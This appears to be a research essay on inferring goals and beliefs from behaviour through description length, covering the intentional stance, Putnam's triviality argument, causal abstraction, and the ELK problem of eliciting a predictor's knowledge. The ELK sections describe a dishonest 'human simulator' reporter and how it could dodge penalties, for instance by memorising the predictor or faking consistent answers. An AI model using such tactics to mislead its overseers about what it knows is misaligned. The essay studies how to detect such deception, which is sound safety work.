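Next we block the corridor, so the system must go two steps north and later two steps south to get past. Encoding each of these four moves takes 0.11 bits under the agent model and 5.3 bits under the device model, which gives each direction other than east a probability of only 2.5%. The agent description is now about 21 bits shorter. Adding a wall-following rule to the device might close the gap for a few extra bits, but the next layout may require yet another rule, while naming the goal takes 6.6 bits however many layouts we try. So the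 evidence for a goal comes from changing the circumstances, and a long run in an empty corridor provides hardly any.

### Goal-directedness by degrees

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) leaves out devices and measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In the simplest case, the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent acts on its goal. The more expected utility a mistake loses, the rarer it is. This policy is the most random of all those that do equally well at the goal, so using it requires as few other assumptions as possible. MacDermott and colleagues choose the β that predicts behaviour best and call the improvement over chance *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

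For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.28. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking from avoiding. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect the thing it supposedly wants.

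MacDermott and colleagues also tested simulated agents on a small windy grid with a cliff along one edge. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agents more random. They then enlarged the target from one square to four, using agents that were optimal for each version. Scores for the reward the agents were maximising fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. But scores stayed high when the method could search for the utility function that best predicted the agents' behaviour. The agents always headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the reward they were maximising.

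MacDermott and colleagues define goals over chosen variables, such as positions on a grid, and exclude the system's own actions. If actions were included, every deterministic system would trivially count as perfectly goal-directed towards whatever actions it takes. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure fails in odd cases. A mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one wandering about if the maze contains no cheese, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns. But if every action has the same expected utility, the measure gives a score of zero, which seems right because the behaviour contains no evidence either way.

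Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals may predict the same movements. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. I think this overstates the problem. Once we have fixed the variables and the environment, the score is as objective as the length of a description in a fixed code, though it doesn't determine which variables we should choose.

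### When a false belief pays for its own bits

So far the observer has needed only goals. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) asked when somebody who knew physics but had no concept of a mind would be forced to add something like a belief to their explanations. They imagine a scientist who rolls a ball down a rugged slope. Within five seconds the ball drops through one of two chutes, and a blob on the floor nearly always gets under the correct chute in time. The slope is so irregular that the scientist can't summarise which releases lead to which chute. She can predict the blob's movements much more simply by working backwards from where the ball will fall and how fast the blob can move, which involves a goal but no belief.

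The scientist then encloses the slope in a sealed, lead-lined box after the ball has set off, and uses a magnet inside to divert the ball from the first chute to the second. If she reasons from the goal alone, she should expect the blob to go to the second chute. But if nothing inside the box can now influence the blob, it must go to the first, as it would have done without the magnet. To predict this, she has to imagine a situation in which the ball takes its usual course. That imagined situation plays the part of a belief. Young children often make the mistake of reasoning from the goal alone in the Sally–Anne test, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and another doll moves it while Sally is away. They expect Sally to look where the marble is now.

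We can measure this in bits in the grid example. Suppose the system wants food, which is on one of 100 squares, and somebody moves the food while the system can't see it. The system makes ten moves towards the old square, all of which are wrong for reaching the new one. If we assume that it knows where the food is, describing each move takes 5.3 bits, or 53 in total. If we assume that it believes the food is still on the old square, describing the ten moves takes 1.1 bits, plus 6.6 to specify that square. Assuming the false belief saves 5.2 bits per move, so it gives a shorter total description from the second move onwards.

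A sceptic might reply that the system has simply become erratic, and use 2 bits to encode each move, as for random behaviour. Attributing the belief then saves only 1.9 bits a move, and the total saving exceeds the bits needed to state the belief at the fourth move.

A rule can further reduce the number of bits needed to specify false beliefs. If we say that the system believes the food is where it last saw it, we can work out the square from the record of what it has seen, and we don't need another 6.6 bits every time the food moves.

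The system might instead want to reach the old square and not care about food. That goal explains the ten moves of a single run just as simply, but if we repeat the experiment with the food in different places, we have to name a new goal each time. A better alternative is that the system wants to reach the place where it last saw food, which fits every run until it reaches the empty square. If it wants food, it should then start searching, which it would have no reason to do if it only wanted to reach that place.

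### Beliefs as updating

A belief should also change sensibly as evidence comes in. McGregor, timorl and Virgo built a theory around this requirement in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) and gave the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They describe a system's behaviour as a *transducer*, which consists of a probability for each possible output and a rule that, after every exchange of output and input, gives a new transducer describing how the system would behave from then on. The theory assumes that time moves in steps, that inputs and outputs come from finite sets, and that the observer knows the whole transducer, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives.

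The observer then imagines a world for the system to act in, called a *teleo-environment*. This world receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a signal of success or failure that the system can't see. The goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. If no other behaviour would do better in the imagined world, the observer may treat the system as believing it is in that world and wanting success there. The imagined world need not resemble the real one. It combines a belief and a goal, and the theory has no general way to separate them.

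The first main result is that the observer can always keep such an interpretation up to date. If a system's behaviour is optimal for an imagined world, its behaviour after any exchange is optimal for an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it assumes the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has.

To see why, suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, and if it fails, it enters room Y, which looks identical. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. A second success adds nothing, so the system should choose B even though it is probably in X. An observer who updates in the way just described will conclude that the system is certain it is in Y. But the observer could instead imagine a world in which success can happen only once. Ordinary Bayesian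 updating then works, and the system believes it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to gain. Both interpretations fit the same behaviour, but the probability the system assigns to being in X is zero on the first and 90% on the second.

The second result is that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some imagined world if and only if the behaviour is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine a world in which any departure from it makes success impossible. Random behaviour can also be optimal, for instance in a world where nothing the system does affects its success, but it can't be the only optimum, because at least one of the deterministic behaviours it mixes must do equally well.

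McGregor and colleagues take this as a challenge to attempts to tell agents from devices by their behaviour. It does show that being optimal for something doesn't distinguish agents from devices. But Orseau and colleagues also give weight to simple goals, and a world that requires exactly the observed behaviour takes about as many bits to describe as the behaviour itself. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory identifies which interpretations are consistent but does not rank them.

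Both results depend on what the system could have done. For a system with limited abilities, the observer can ask whether it does as well as any other with the same limits. Belief updating then still works for some kinds of limit but not others. The counterexample is based on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle in decision theory. In a simple version, the driver must leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses his exit. The only optimal policy for a driver without memory is to turn off with probability ½ at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver who updated his beliefs after passing the first exit would always take the second, but a driver following this policy takes it only half the time.

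### What external behaviour leaves open about beliefs

Most of these methods would not tell the SmartVault's developers what they want to know about the predictor. The balloon experiments and the mouse measure are ways to infer what a system wants, on the assumption that it knows its surroundings. The developers already have a good idea of what the predictor was trained to do and want to know what it believes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) starts from known goals and recovers a model of the world from an agent's behaviour, but that model is meant to describe how the environment actually works, not how the agent pictures it.

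Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that we may be unable to predict an agent's choice from its past behaviour even when we know its goal. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for patients with high and low values of a blood-pressure variable. They construct two causal models that both fit what the AI has learned, and in both the second treatment is better overall, by 60% to 40%. The models disagree once another drug fixes the blood-pressure variable at 1 for every patient. In one model, the second treatment then succeeds in 80% of cases and the first in 20%. In the other, the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%. An AI that believed either model would have behaved identically before the new drug, so we can't tell from its record which treatment it will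 now choose. A related impossibility result shows that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's preferences either.

The observer in McGregor and colleagues' theory knows the whole transducer, and therefore knows what the AI would do for patients on the second drug. Developers, however, have only a finite set of tests, and the doctored footage in the vault is not among the scenes they understand.

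Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't show how it represents a belief. McGregor and colleagues note that someone can believe there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49, although both descriptions are true in exactly the same situations. Their theory can't express this difference. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, work with internal states instead. They assign each internal state of a system a probability distribution over the hidden state of the world, and require that these distributions change by Bayes' rule and that the system's actions be optimal given them. This links beliefs to the system's internal states, but an observer still has to propose the assignment.

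Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for false beliefs inside a real model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate mazes written as text. They used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to decode a rough map of each maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze were right according to the decoded map, as we would expect if the model were acting sensibly on false beliefs.

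However, the decoded maps predicted the model's moves less well overall than the true mazes did. About 87% of its moves were optimal in the true maze, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this partly to forcing a blurred map to give one exact position each for the model and its goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true mazes, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as right. When they altered the activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probe had read the map, the moves did not change, so the model may not have been using the map at that point to decide where to go.

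## Counting the length of the interpretation itself

An interpretation is stated in terms of beliefs, but the data it has to compress consist of dots, activations or printed words. It therefore needs a *mapping* that specifies which physical states count as which beliefs. In his Game of Life example, Dennett assumed that the observer had already settled which glider streams stand for which chess moves. Stating the mapping takes bits too, and if we don't count them, we can find almost any belief in almost anything.

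A simple example is a small model that plays a cup game. A ball starts under the left of two cups. At each step the model receives the word "swap" or "stay" and answers "left" or "right". It has ten internal cells, each on or off. Cell 1 is off at first and flips at every swap, so it is on whenever the ball is on the right. The other nine cells turn on and off at random. The model answers according to cell 1, except that a random 10% of its answers are wrong. We might say that it believes the ball is where the swaps have put it, and that it wants to point to the ball.

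### A stone that follows the ball

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly argued that the molecules of a wall move in so many ways that some of their movements must match the steps of a word processor. If they were right, saying that a system carries out a particular computation would mean nothing.

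We can illustrate Putnam's argument by watching a stone next to the model through 20 steps of a game. Small outside influences keep changing the stone, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. We record its 20 states and label each one "believes left" or "believes right", according to where the ball was at the time. Under this mapping, the stone followed the ball perfectly. But the labels take 20 bits, plus the bits needed to identify the states, and a plain list of the ball's positions would also take 20 bits. All the information about the ball is in the mapping. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also argues that Putnam relabels the states after the fact.

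The model's mapping is "cell 1 off means left, on means right". It takes log₂ 10 bits to pick out the cell and one more bit to say which state means left, for a total of 4.3 bits however long the game lasts.

Most philosophers reply to Putnam that a mapping must do more than match one run. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the natural requirement is that it also be right about what the system would have done with other inputs. The stone fails, because it would have gone through the same states whatever happened to the cups. But the requirement may not be enough if we can define states as we like, for instance by joining unrelated physical states with "or".

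Suppose we replace the stone with a recorder that only stores every move. It is in a different state after every possible history of the game, and there are 2,097,150 histories of up to 20 moves. If we label each of these states "left" or "right" to match the ball's position, the recorder follows the ball in every possible game up to that length. The labels take about 2.1 million bits.

We could also use a much shorter mapping, perhaps only 30 bits long, that reads the recorder as believing "right" whenever the number of stored swaps is odd. But then the mapping does all the tracking of the ball, and the recorder only supplies the swaps.

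### Millhouse's criterion

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse (2019) proposed a way to choose between such interpretations. He treats a computational interpretation as a pair of functions, one mapping the states of the physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and the other mapping the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. For any input the machine could receive, the corresponding intervention must lead the system to a state that maps to the machine's resulting state. Millhouse ranks the interpretations that meet this condition by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that computes both functions.

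His later paper *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* explains that implementation comes in degrees on this view, and that the length of a mapping counts relative to the complexity of the machine. Describing an abstract machine that follows a ball between two cups might take only 30 bits. The model's mapping is a small fraction of that length, while the recorder's counting rule is about as long as the machine's description. A 30-bit mapping would be negligible if the machine were as complex as a chess program.

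Millhouse extended the idea from computers to patterns in general in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). The Santa Fe Institute, where he then worked, summarised his view as saying that the more complex the interpretation we need to see a pattern, the less likely the pattern is to be real. His example of a spurious pattern is a signal that researchers found when they scanned a dead salmon's brain, which correlated with taking another's perspective. He thinks Dennett's test leaves out the interpretive work that scientists do before they have a pattern to compress.

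Millhouse raises another objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett regards a high-level model as a compressed version of a system's detailed behavior, and Millhouse argues that this doesn't fit how data scientists work. It doesn't fit the chess player in the Game of Life either, because the chess interpretation compresses the moves but not the screen. Millhouse's criterion instead measures how hard it is to get from the cells to the chess position.

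A computer with virtual memory keeps moving data from one physical location to another, so it might seem to need a long mapping too. Joslin argued in 2006 that such features are a problem for any account based on mappings. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. One reason to agree is that the computer also stores a table of where everything is, so a mapping can use the table instead of listing the locations. Something similar could be true of a neural network that stores the same information in different places on different occasions.

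Another response to Putnam is to use context, rather than length, to choose the mapping. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues that a system computes something only relative to a labelling scheme, and that we can have good reasons to use one scheme over another. This works well for a language model's outputs, because a word like "left" already has a public meaning that nobody chose for this model's benefit. No public convention assigns meanings to the model's activations, so anyone who reads beliefs from them has to supply the mapping and should count its length in bits.

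### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer on which the programs run. Changing the machine lengthens the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of an emulator that lets the new machine run the old one's programs. If emulators take 500 bits, a 10,000-bit mapping will stay shorter than a 20,000-bit one when the machine changes, but a 4-bit mapping may not stay shorter than a 30-bit one.

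Someone determined to find beliefs in the stone could choose a machine with the stone's 20 labels built in, so that a very short program would output them. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, report a standard answer: use a universal machine so small that any such bias is negligible. A small machine has no room for the recorder's 2.1 million labels, but it could still favour one short mapping over another, and its size also depends on how we describe it.

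Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examines an argument for a method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. He finds that the argument does not justify a preference for simplicity, because its notion of simplicity is itself an assumption about what to expect. The same problem applies to the length of a mapping. Length gives a consistent way to penalise mappings that contain the answer, but two people who start with different machines can disagree about close cases without either making a mistake.

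### Aligning any algorithm with any network

The recorder has a counterpart in research on neural networks. A popular method, *causal abstraction*, tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm by changing its activations. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One algorithm for this task stores the order of the names in a variable and uses it to choose the answer.

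Researchers run the network on one sentence, replace part of its activations with the corresponding part from a run on another sentence, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give if its variable took its value from the other sentence. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which it does.

Researchers need an *alignment map* to know which part of a layer's activations to replace. The map converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable, and converts them back after the replacement. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs it.

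The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and has, for each answer, some activations that would produce it. Because the inputs stay distinct, an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's variable from a layer's activations, just as the counting rule computes the ball's position from the recorder. The map can then use those activations that make the rest of the network give the right answer.

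This is harder to dismiss than Putnam's stone, because the alignment holds under intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says philosophers had assumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would rule out trivial interpretations.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. Yet a nonlinear map aligned the name-order algorithm perfectly with models of every size before training, when their weights were random. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to this only once the model was fully trained.

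A second experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. It received four vectors and had to output whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, the algorithms that compare the vectors in pairs seemed to fit the earlier layers better than the third, but with nonlinear maps they fitted every layer almost perfectly. Even when the network's weights were random, the most complex map reached over 80%. An algorithm that begins by copying the first vector stayed at about 50% with every map, perhaps because even the largest map was too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it.

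The maps also did badly when Sutter and colleagues trained them on sentences with some names and tested them on sentences with others, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names. A map that memorises names gets longer with every name it covers, as the recorder's list of labels does with every history.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the complexity of a map against its accuracy. A two-part code expresses both in bits, but the result still depends on the code for maps. A linear map can still take many bits to describe. An orthogonal matrix, the kind used here, has 120 free parameters for a layer of 16 neurons and about 524,000 for a layer of 1,024.

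### What the weights already determine

Even an interpretation with a short mapping may have nothing left to compress. Suñé and Martínez use the *conditional* complexity K(S|T), the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T as input. If S is a network's outputs and T is its weights, its inputs and any random numbers it uses, K(S|T) is tiny, because the program only has to run the network. The SmartVault's developers can likewise reproduce the predictor's footage exactly, so no belief they attribute to the predictor will make their description of the footage appreciably shorter.

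We could instead count the weights as part of the description. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to state. If each output is one of 50,000 word pieces, a bit map needs 15.6 bits per output, so the weights become shorter than the bit map after about a billion outputs. An interpretation is much shorter to begin with, but some of its predictions are wrong. If correcting them takes an average of one bit per output, then after 16 billion outputs the corrections alone are as long as the weights, which need no corrections. In a long enough record, an exact description will be shorter than any interpretation that continues to need corrections.

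As in the Game of Life, the intentional stance mainly saves computation. This network performs about two billion arithmetical operations for each output, but a person who knows what it believes may be able to guess the answer at once. Dennett gives the example of someone who ducks when you throw a brick at him. We can easily predict this, but we could never do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals through his nerves. Dennett thinks we might accept "quite a steep price in errors" for so large a saving.

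Ordinary measures of information don't capture this saving because, as *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) explains, they assume an observer with unlimited memory and computing power. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) describes an extreme case, a generator that expands a seed of k bits into 2^(k²) bits. A ten-bit seed would expand into 2¹⁰⁰ bits, so the resulting string has a very short description that nobody could unpack.

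*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a two-part code with a time limit. The code uses whichever program runs within the limit and gives the shortest total description on average. The length of this program, which the paper calls *epiplexity*, measures the structure that an observer with that much time can see. The remaining bits measure what looks random to that observer. An interpretation would belong to the program and its errors to the remaining bits.

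Limiting the computation allowed per output changes which description of the billion-weight network is best. With a limit of one million operations, running the network is ruled out, so an interpretation may be the best description available even to people who have the weights. With a limit of ten billion, they can run it, and the weights are again the best description of a long record. Nozick's objection then returns, because the Martian has no time limit and so doesn't need to attribute beliefs. Dennett could answer that there is an objective fact about which description is best at each limit, and that people and Martians merely have different limits. But he would have to give up the idea that compression by itself makes a belief real.

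Limiting running time also doesn't limit the time it takes to find a description, so a short, fast routine could still give Dennett's frame F a pattern that no one can see.

Instead of setting a fixed limit, we could count running time in bits. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Two billion operations then add 31 bits and a thousand add 10, so predicting an output from the network's beliefs would save only 21 bits. Even the 10¹⁸ applications of the rule behind one move in the Game of Life would add no more than 60 bits. Whether the intentional stance saves an enormous amount or very little depends on how we convert time into bits, and Dennett doesn't specify how to do this.

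### Which data to compress

In the cup game, the number of bits the interpretation saves also depends on which data we encode. Suppose that stating the interpretation takes 40 bits, including the 10% rate of slips, and that we know the moves in advance. Each answer takes one bit in a bit map and an average of 0.47 bits with the interpretation. If we include the ten cells, each step takes 11 bits in a bit map. The interpretation predicts cell 1 exactly but does not predict the other nine, which still take nine bits. It also requires the 4.3-bit mapping.

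| Data | Bits without the interpretation | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in one game of 20 steps | 20 | 49 |
| Answers in one game of 100 steps | 100 | 87 |
| Answers and cells in one game of 20 steps | 220 | 234 |
| Answers and cells in one game of 100 steps | 1,100 | 991 |
| Probabilities of the answers in all games of up to 20 steps | at least 2.1 million | 40 |

By Dennett's standard, the same model has no belief about the ball in a game of 20 steps but has one in a game of 100. If we describe only the model's answers, the interpretation becomes the shorter description at the 76th step. If we also describe the cells, this happens at the 29th step, because cell 1 never slips.

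The last row of the table describes a statistical ensemble, meaning everything the model might do and how probable it is. The alternative to the interpretation is a list with an entry for each of the 2,097,150 histories, and there are no errors to record because the interpretation gives the right probabilities. In The Bactra Review, Cosma Shalizi pointed out that Dennett considers only single signals and that an ensemble is easier to describe, because randomness becomes highly compressible. For example, tossing a coin is enough to reproduce the statistics of coin tossing. A model that ignored the ball and answered at random would therefore pass the test as easily as this one, so a short description of an ensemble is not evidence of a belief.

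Shalizi also mentions a technique for building the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as possible, and a proof that this model is essentially unique. The technique puts two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. For the cup game this produces two states, one for an even number of swaps and one for an odd number, while a model that answered at random would have one state. Nobody has to propose a mapping, but the method only shows that the model's answers depend on one bit of its history. We still have to decide whether to call that bit a belief about a ball.

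It also can't show how the model works. If we replaced cell 1 with a recorder and had the model count the stored swaps each time it answers, the answers would be the same, and so would every verdict based on them. The verdict changes if the data include the internal states, because we can predict the new cells directly from the moves, without mentioning the ball. Attributing a belief about the ball's position then saves bits only on the answers.

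McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that this dependence on data defeats the whole approach. Suppose that some structure in the world produces a pattern that compresses a set of measurements better than a spurious rival does. We can rearrange the other causes at work to produce new measurements that the rival compresses better, even though the structure still produces its pattern. McAllister also rejects prediction as a test, because any pattern is present in new data with some amount of noise, and he thinks any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that all patterns are real.

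The first point is correct about any single set of data and is a good reason to test an interpretation in many circumstances. The second is less convincing. A spurious pattern may be "present" in new data with enough noise added, but if it no longer saves any bits, it fails by a standard that we did not have to pick. The code and the range of circumstances are still arbitrary.

McAllister is also right that one set of data can contain several real patterns. Measurements of sea height, for example, show the effects of the Earth's rotation, uneven gravity and the tides. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, whose definition he quotes, count a pattern as real only if no other real pattern of lower *logical depth* supports the same predictions. Logical depth is roughly the time a near-shortest program takes to produce the data. McAllister objects that this definition allows at most one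 real pattern in each set of data, and he sees no reason to think that only one structure in the world lies behind each set.

Suñé and Martínez stress that most patterns in science cover only part of the data. Geneticists study stretches of DNA in which one pair of letters is unusually common, although knowing where these stretches are isn't enough to reconstruct the genome. Beliefs also cover only part of the data. If the cup model could phrase each answer in 64 equally likely ways, the bit map would need seven bits per answer, and the interpretation would still save only about half a bit. The saving would fall from 53% of the total to less than 8%, but the interpretation would predict which cup the model chose just as well as before.

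## Description length as a test of explanations of a model's predictions

People who say that the predictor knows about the tampering usually argue that it could not have predicted the doctored footage otherwise. This argument suggests a different test from Dennett's: a model knows a fact if that fact is part of the best short explanation of why the model's predictions succeed. Some of Christiano and colleagues' ideas for training an honest reporter come close to this test, though they did not adopt it as a definition. Later work at the Alignment Research Center, which published their report, also comes close.

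Dennett's test starts from a record of what a system does and requires a shorter description of that record, while the explanation test starts from the fact that the model's predictions are right and requires an explanation of why they are. For example, if a program always outputs "TRUE", the words "always TRUE" describe its outputs completely but don't explain why its code never outputs anything else.

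An explanation of a model's predictions has to refer to the model's internals. Two predictors that always produce the same footage from the same inputs have the same beliefs on Dennett's test, but they may have different beliefs on the explanation test, because one might work out where the diamond goes while the other looks up the footage in an enormous table.

Dennett's test also leaves out the length of the mapping from physical states to beliefs. Christiano and colleagues count the full length of a reporter, which is a similar mapping.

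### Using the reporter to compress the predictor

A direct translator works like a dictionary. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's Bayes net are equal. If we changed the net so that those variables meant something else, its answers would stop making sense. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, so it would keep giving plausible answers with almost any predictor.

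Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter for working with many different predictors. A reporter "works" with a predictor if, roughly, its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage. If reporter r works with N predictors, the penalty is log N. In base 2, this is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual predictor from those N. Adding the reporter's own length, C(r), gives

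C(r) + log₂ N,

which is a two-part code that states the reporter first and then the predictor with the reporter's help.

Suppose describing the predictor alone takes a million bits. A 100,000-bit direct translator might rule out so many predictors that specifying the actual one takes only 600,000 more bits, for a total of 700,000. A 50,000-bit human simulator rules out hardly any, so its total is about 1,050,000. The direct translator gives the shorter description because it contains information about how the predictor is organised.

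Nobody can count the predictors, so the proposed algorithm searches for a simpler predictor p′ with which the reporter would work equally well. If p is the actual predictor, the reporter then pays

C(r) + C(p) − C(p′),

leaving aside a term for implausible answers. Christiano and colleagues measure complexity by the sum of the squared parameters. The search has an easy way out, because a predictor that is certain nothing interesting will happen is very simple, and most reporters' answers about it look plausible. They would therefore also need to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to stay where it is from one moment to the next.

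A dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising the actual predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. It would then work with exactly one predictor, so log₂ N would be zero. But memorising the predictor takes a million bits, so the total is again 1,050,000 as long as a bit of the reporter counts the same as a bit of the predictor, as Christiano and colleagues require.

The method fails when the predictor is short. Suppose the predictor simulates every atom in the vault from a few physical laws and takes only 20,000 bits to state. The human simulator's total is then at most 70,000 bits. The direct translator's total is at least 100,000 bits, because it has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. A direct translator has a lower total than the human simulator only if it saves more bits on the predictor than it adds elsewhere, and it can't save more than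 the predictor's whole length.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life. Their predictor applies the game's rules to individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a 13-cell pattern that moves in a straight line. The direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells for every kind of object, and a pattern with twice as many cells takes about twice as many bits. People's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so for large enough objects, simulating the people takes fewer bits than translating directly. Millhouse's criterion would also count the length of those patterns against the direct translator's honest mapping.

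### Checking a reporter's answers against one another

A large set of answers may show that the reporter is reasoning like a person, even if each answer looks plausible by itself. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who nearly always succeeds. The vault stops him 1% of the time, and another 1% of the time it tampers with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. This is the first step in corrupting the camera, and the predictor assigns tampering a probability of 49% in these cases. People notice the access but see no significance in it, so they put the probability at 1%.

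In these cases the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe concludes that the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the camera, and finds the two equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, with no correlation between them. The human simulator's reports are negatively correlated because it works backwards from the footage, and we could penalise that correlation.

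A dishonest reporter might learn to disguise such correlations. To do so, it would have to find out where people's model of the vault is wrong. A model only slightly better than people's might reveal most of these errors, so the reporter might not need to run the predictor many times. If people's model has size N, the slightly better model might have size 2N and the predictor's model 10¹²N. Faking consistency would then take far less computation than translating honestly.

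### Compressing the reporter and examining its reasons

What people know about diamonds could also shorten the description of the direct translator. We could specify a broad family of functions, rather than which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, and choose the function that fits a few facts: diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and occur in the Earth's mantle. If these facts are enough to single out diamonds, we can check the result against the rest of what people know about them. Suppose the family and the facts take 15,000 bits to state. The direct translator and the 20,000-bit predictor then take at most 35,000 bits together, which is less than the human simulator takes by itself.

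The family must exclude the human simulator, which is difficult because the simulator's answers also fit everything people believe about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues hope that training could find a suitable family, but aren't sure one exists.

They were most hopeful about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at ten minutes to still be there at eleven. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because of something in the predictor, perhaps a strong connection between a unit for the diamond's presence at ten minutes and another for its presence at eleven. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

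A reason in this sense is a way to verify that the answers are consistent, ideally without running the whole model on many inputs. We might prefer the reporter with the simpler reason, or one whose consistency comes from the predictor rather than the reporter itself. We could also treat honesty as the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the parts of two models of the same reality. A reason supports this hypothesis if we would be much more likely to find it with an honest reporter than with a random one. The human simulator's consistency is weak evidence of honesty, since a search for consistent stories will find them whether or not they are true.

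This strategy comes closest to the explanation test, because it involves finding which facts about the predictor explain why it agrees with what people know. But Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet say what a reason was.

### Whether a prediction has its normal cause

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need the reporter. We first collect scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. We then look for an explanation of why the model predicts such a specific pattern, in which several cameras show the same diamond from different angles with little change over time. For a new scene, we ask whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

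If the model simulates physics, the explanation of its prediction might be that the cameras pick up photons reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer applies. It wouldn't apply to a perfect replica either.

The explanation must be about the model's weights and inputs. An explanation that the model predicts a diamond because training made it match reality, and the cameras really do show a diamond, would be just as true of the doctored footage.

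Suppose that two sensors in the Game of Life, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and that each detects a live cell on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%. A model reproduces the 0.01% rate by filling a grid at random and applying the rules to every cell. It contains no variable for a glider, yet the correlation arises because gliders form by chance and travel from A to B. A crude calculation of how often this happens gives 0.004%, which is much closer to the true rate than the estimate that assumes independence.

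In a million steps, B follows A in this way about 100 times. A code that treats the sensors as independent needs about 520 more bits to record these events than a code based on the true rate, while a code based on the crude glider estimate needs about 46 more. Using the glider estimate instead of assuming independence therefore saves about 475 bits. Stating the glider's shape takes nine bits, one for each cell of a three-by-three block, which leaves plenty for describing how it moves.

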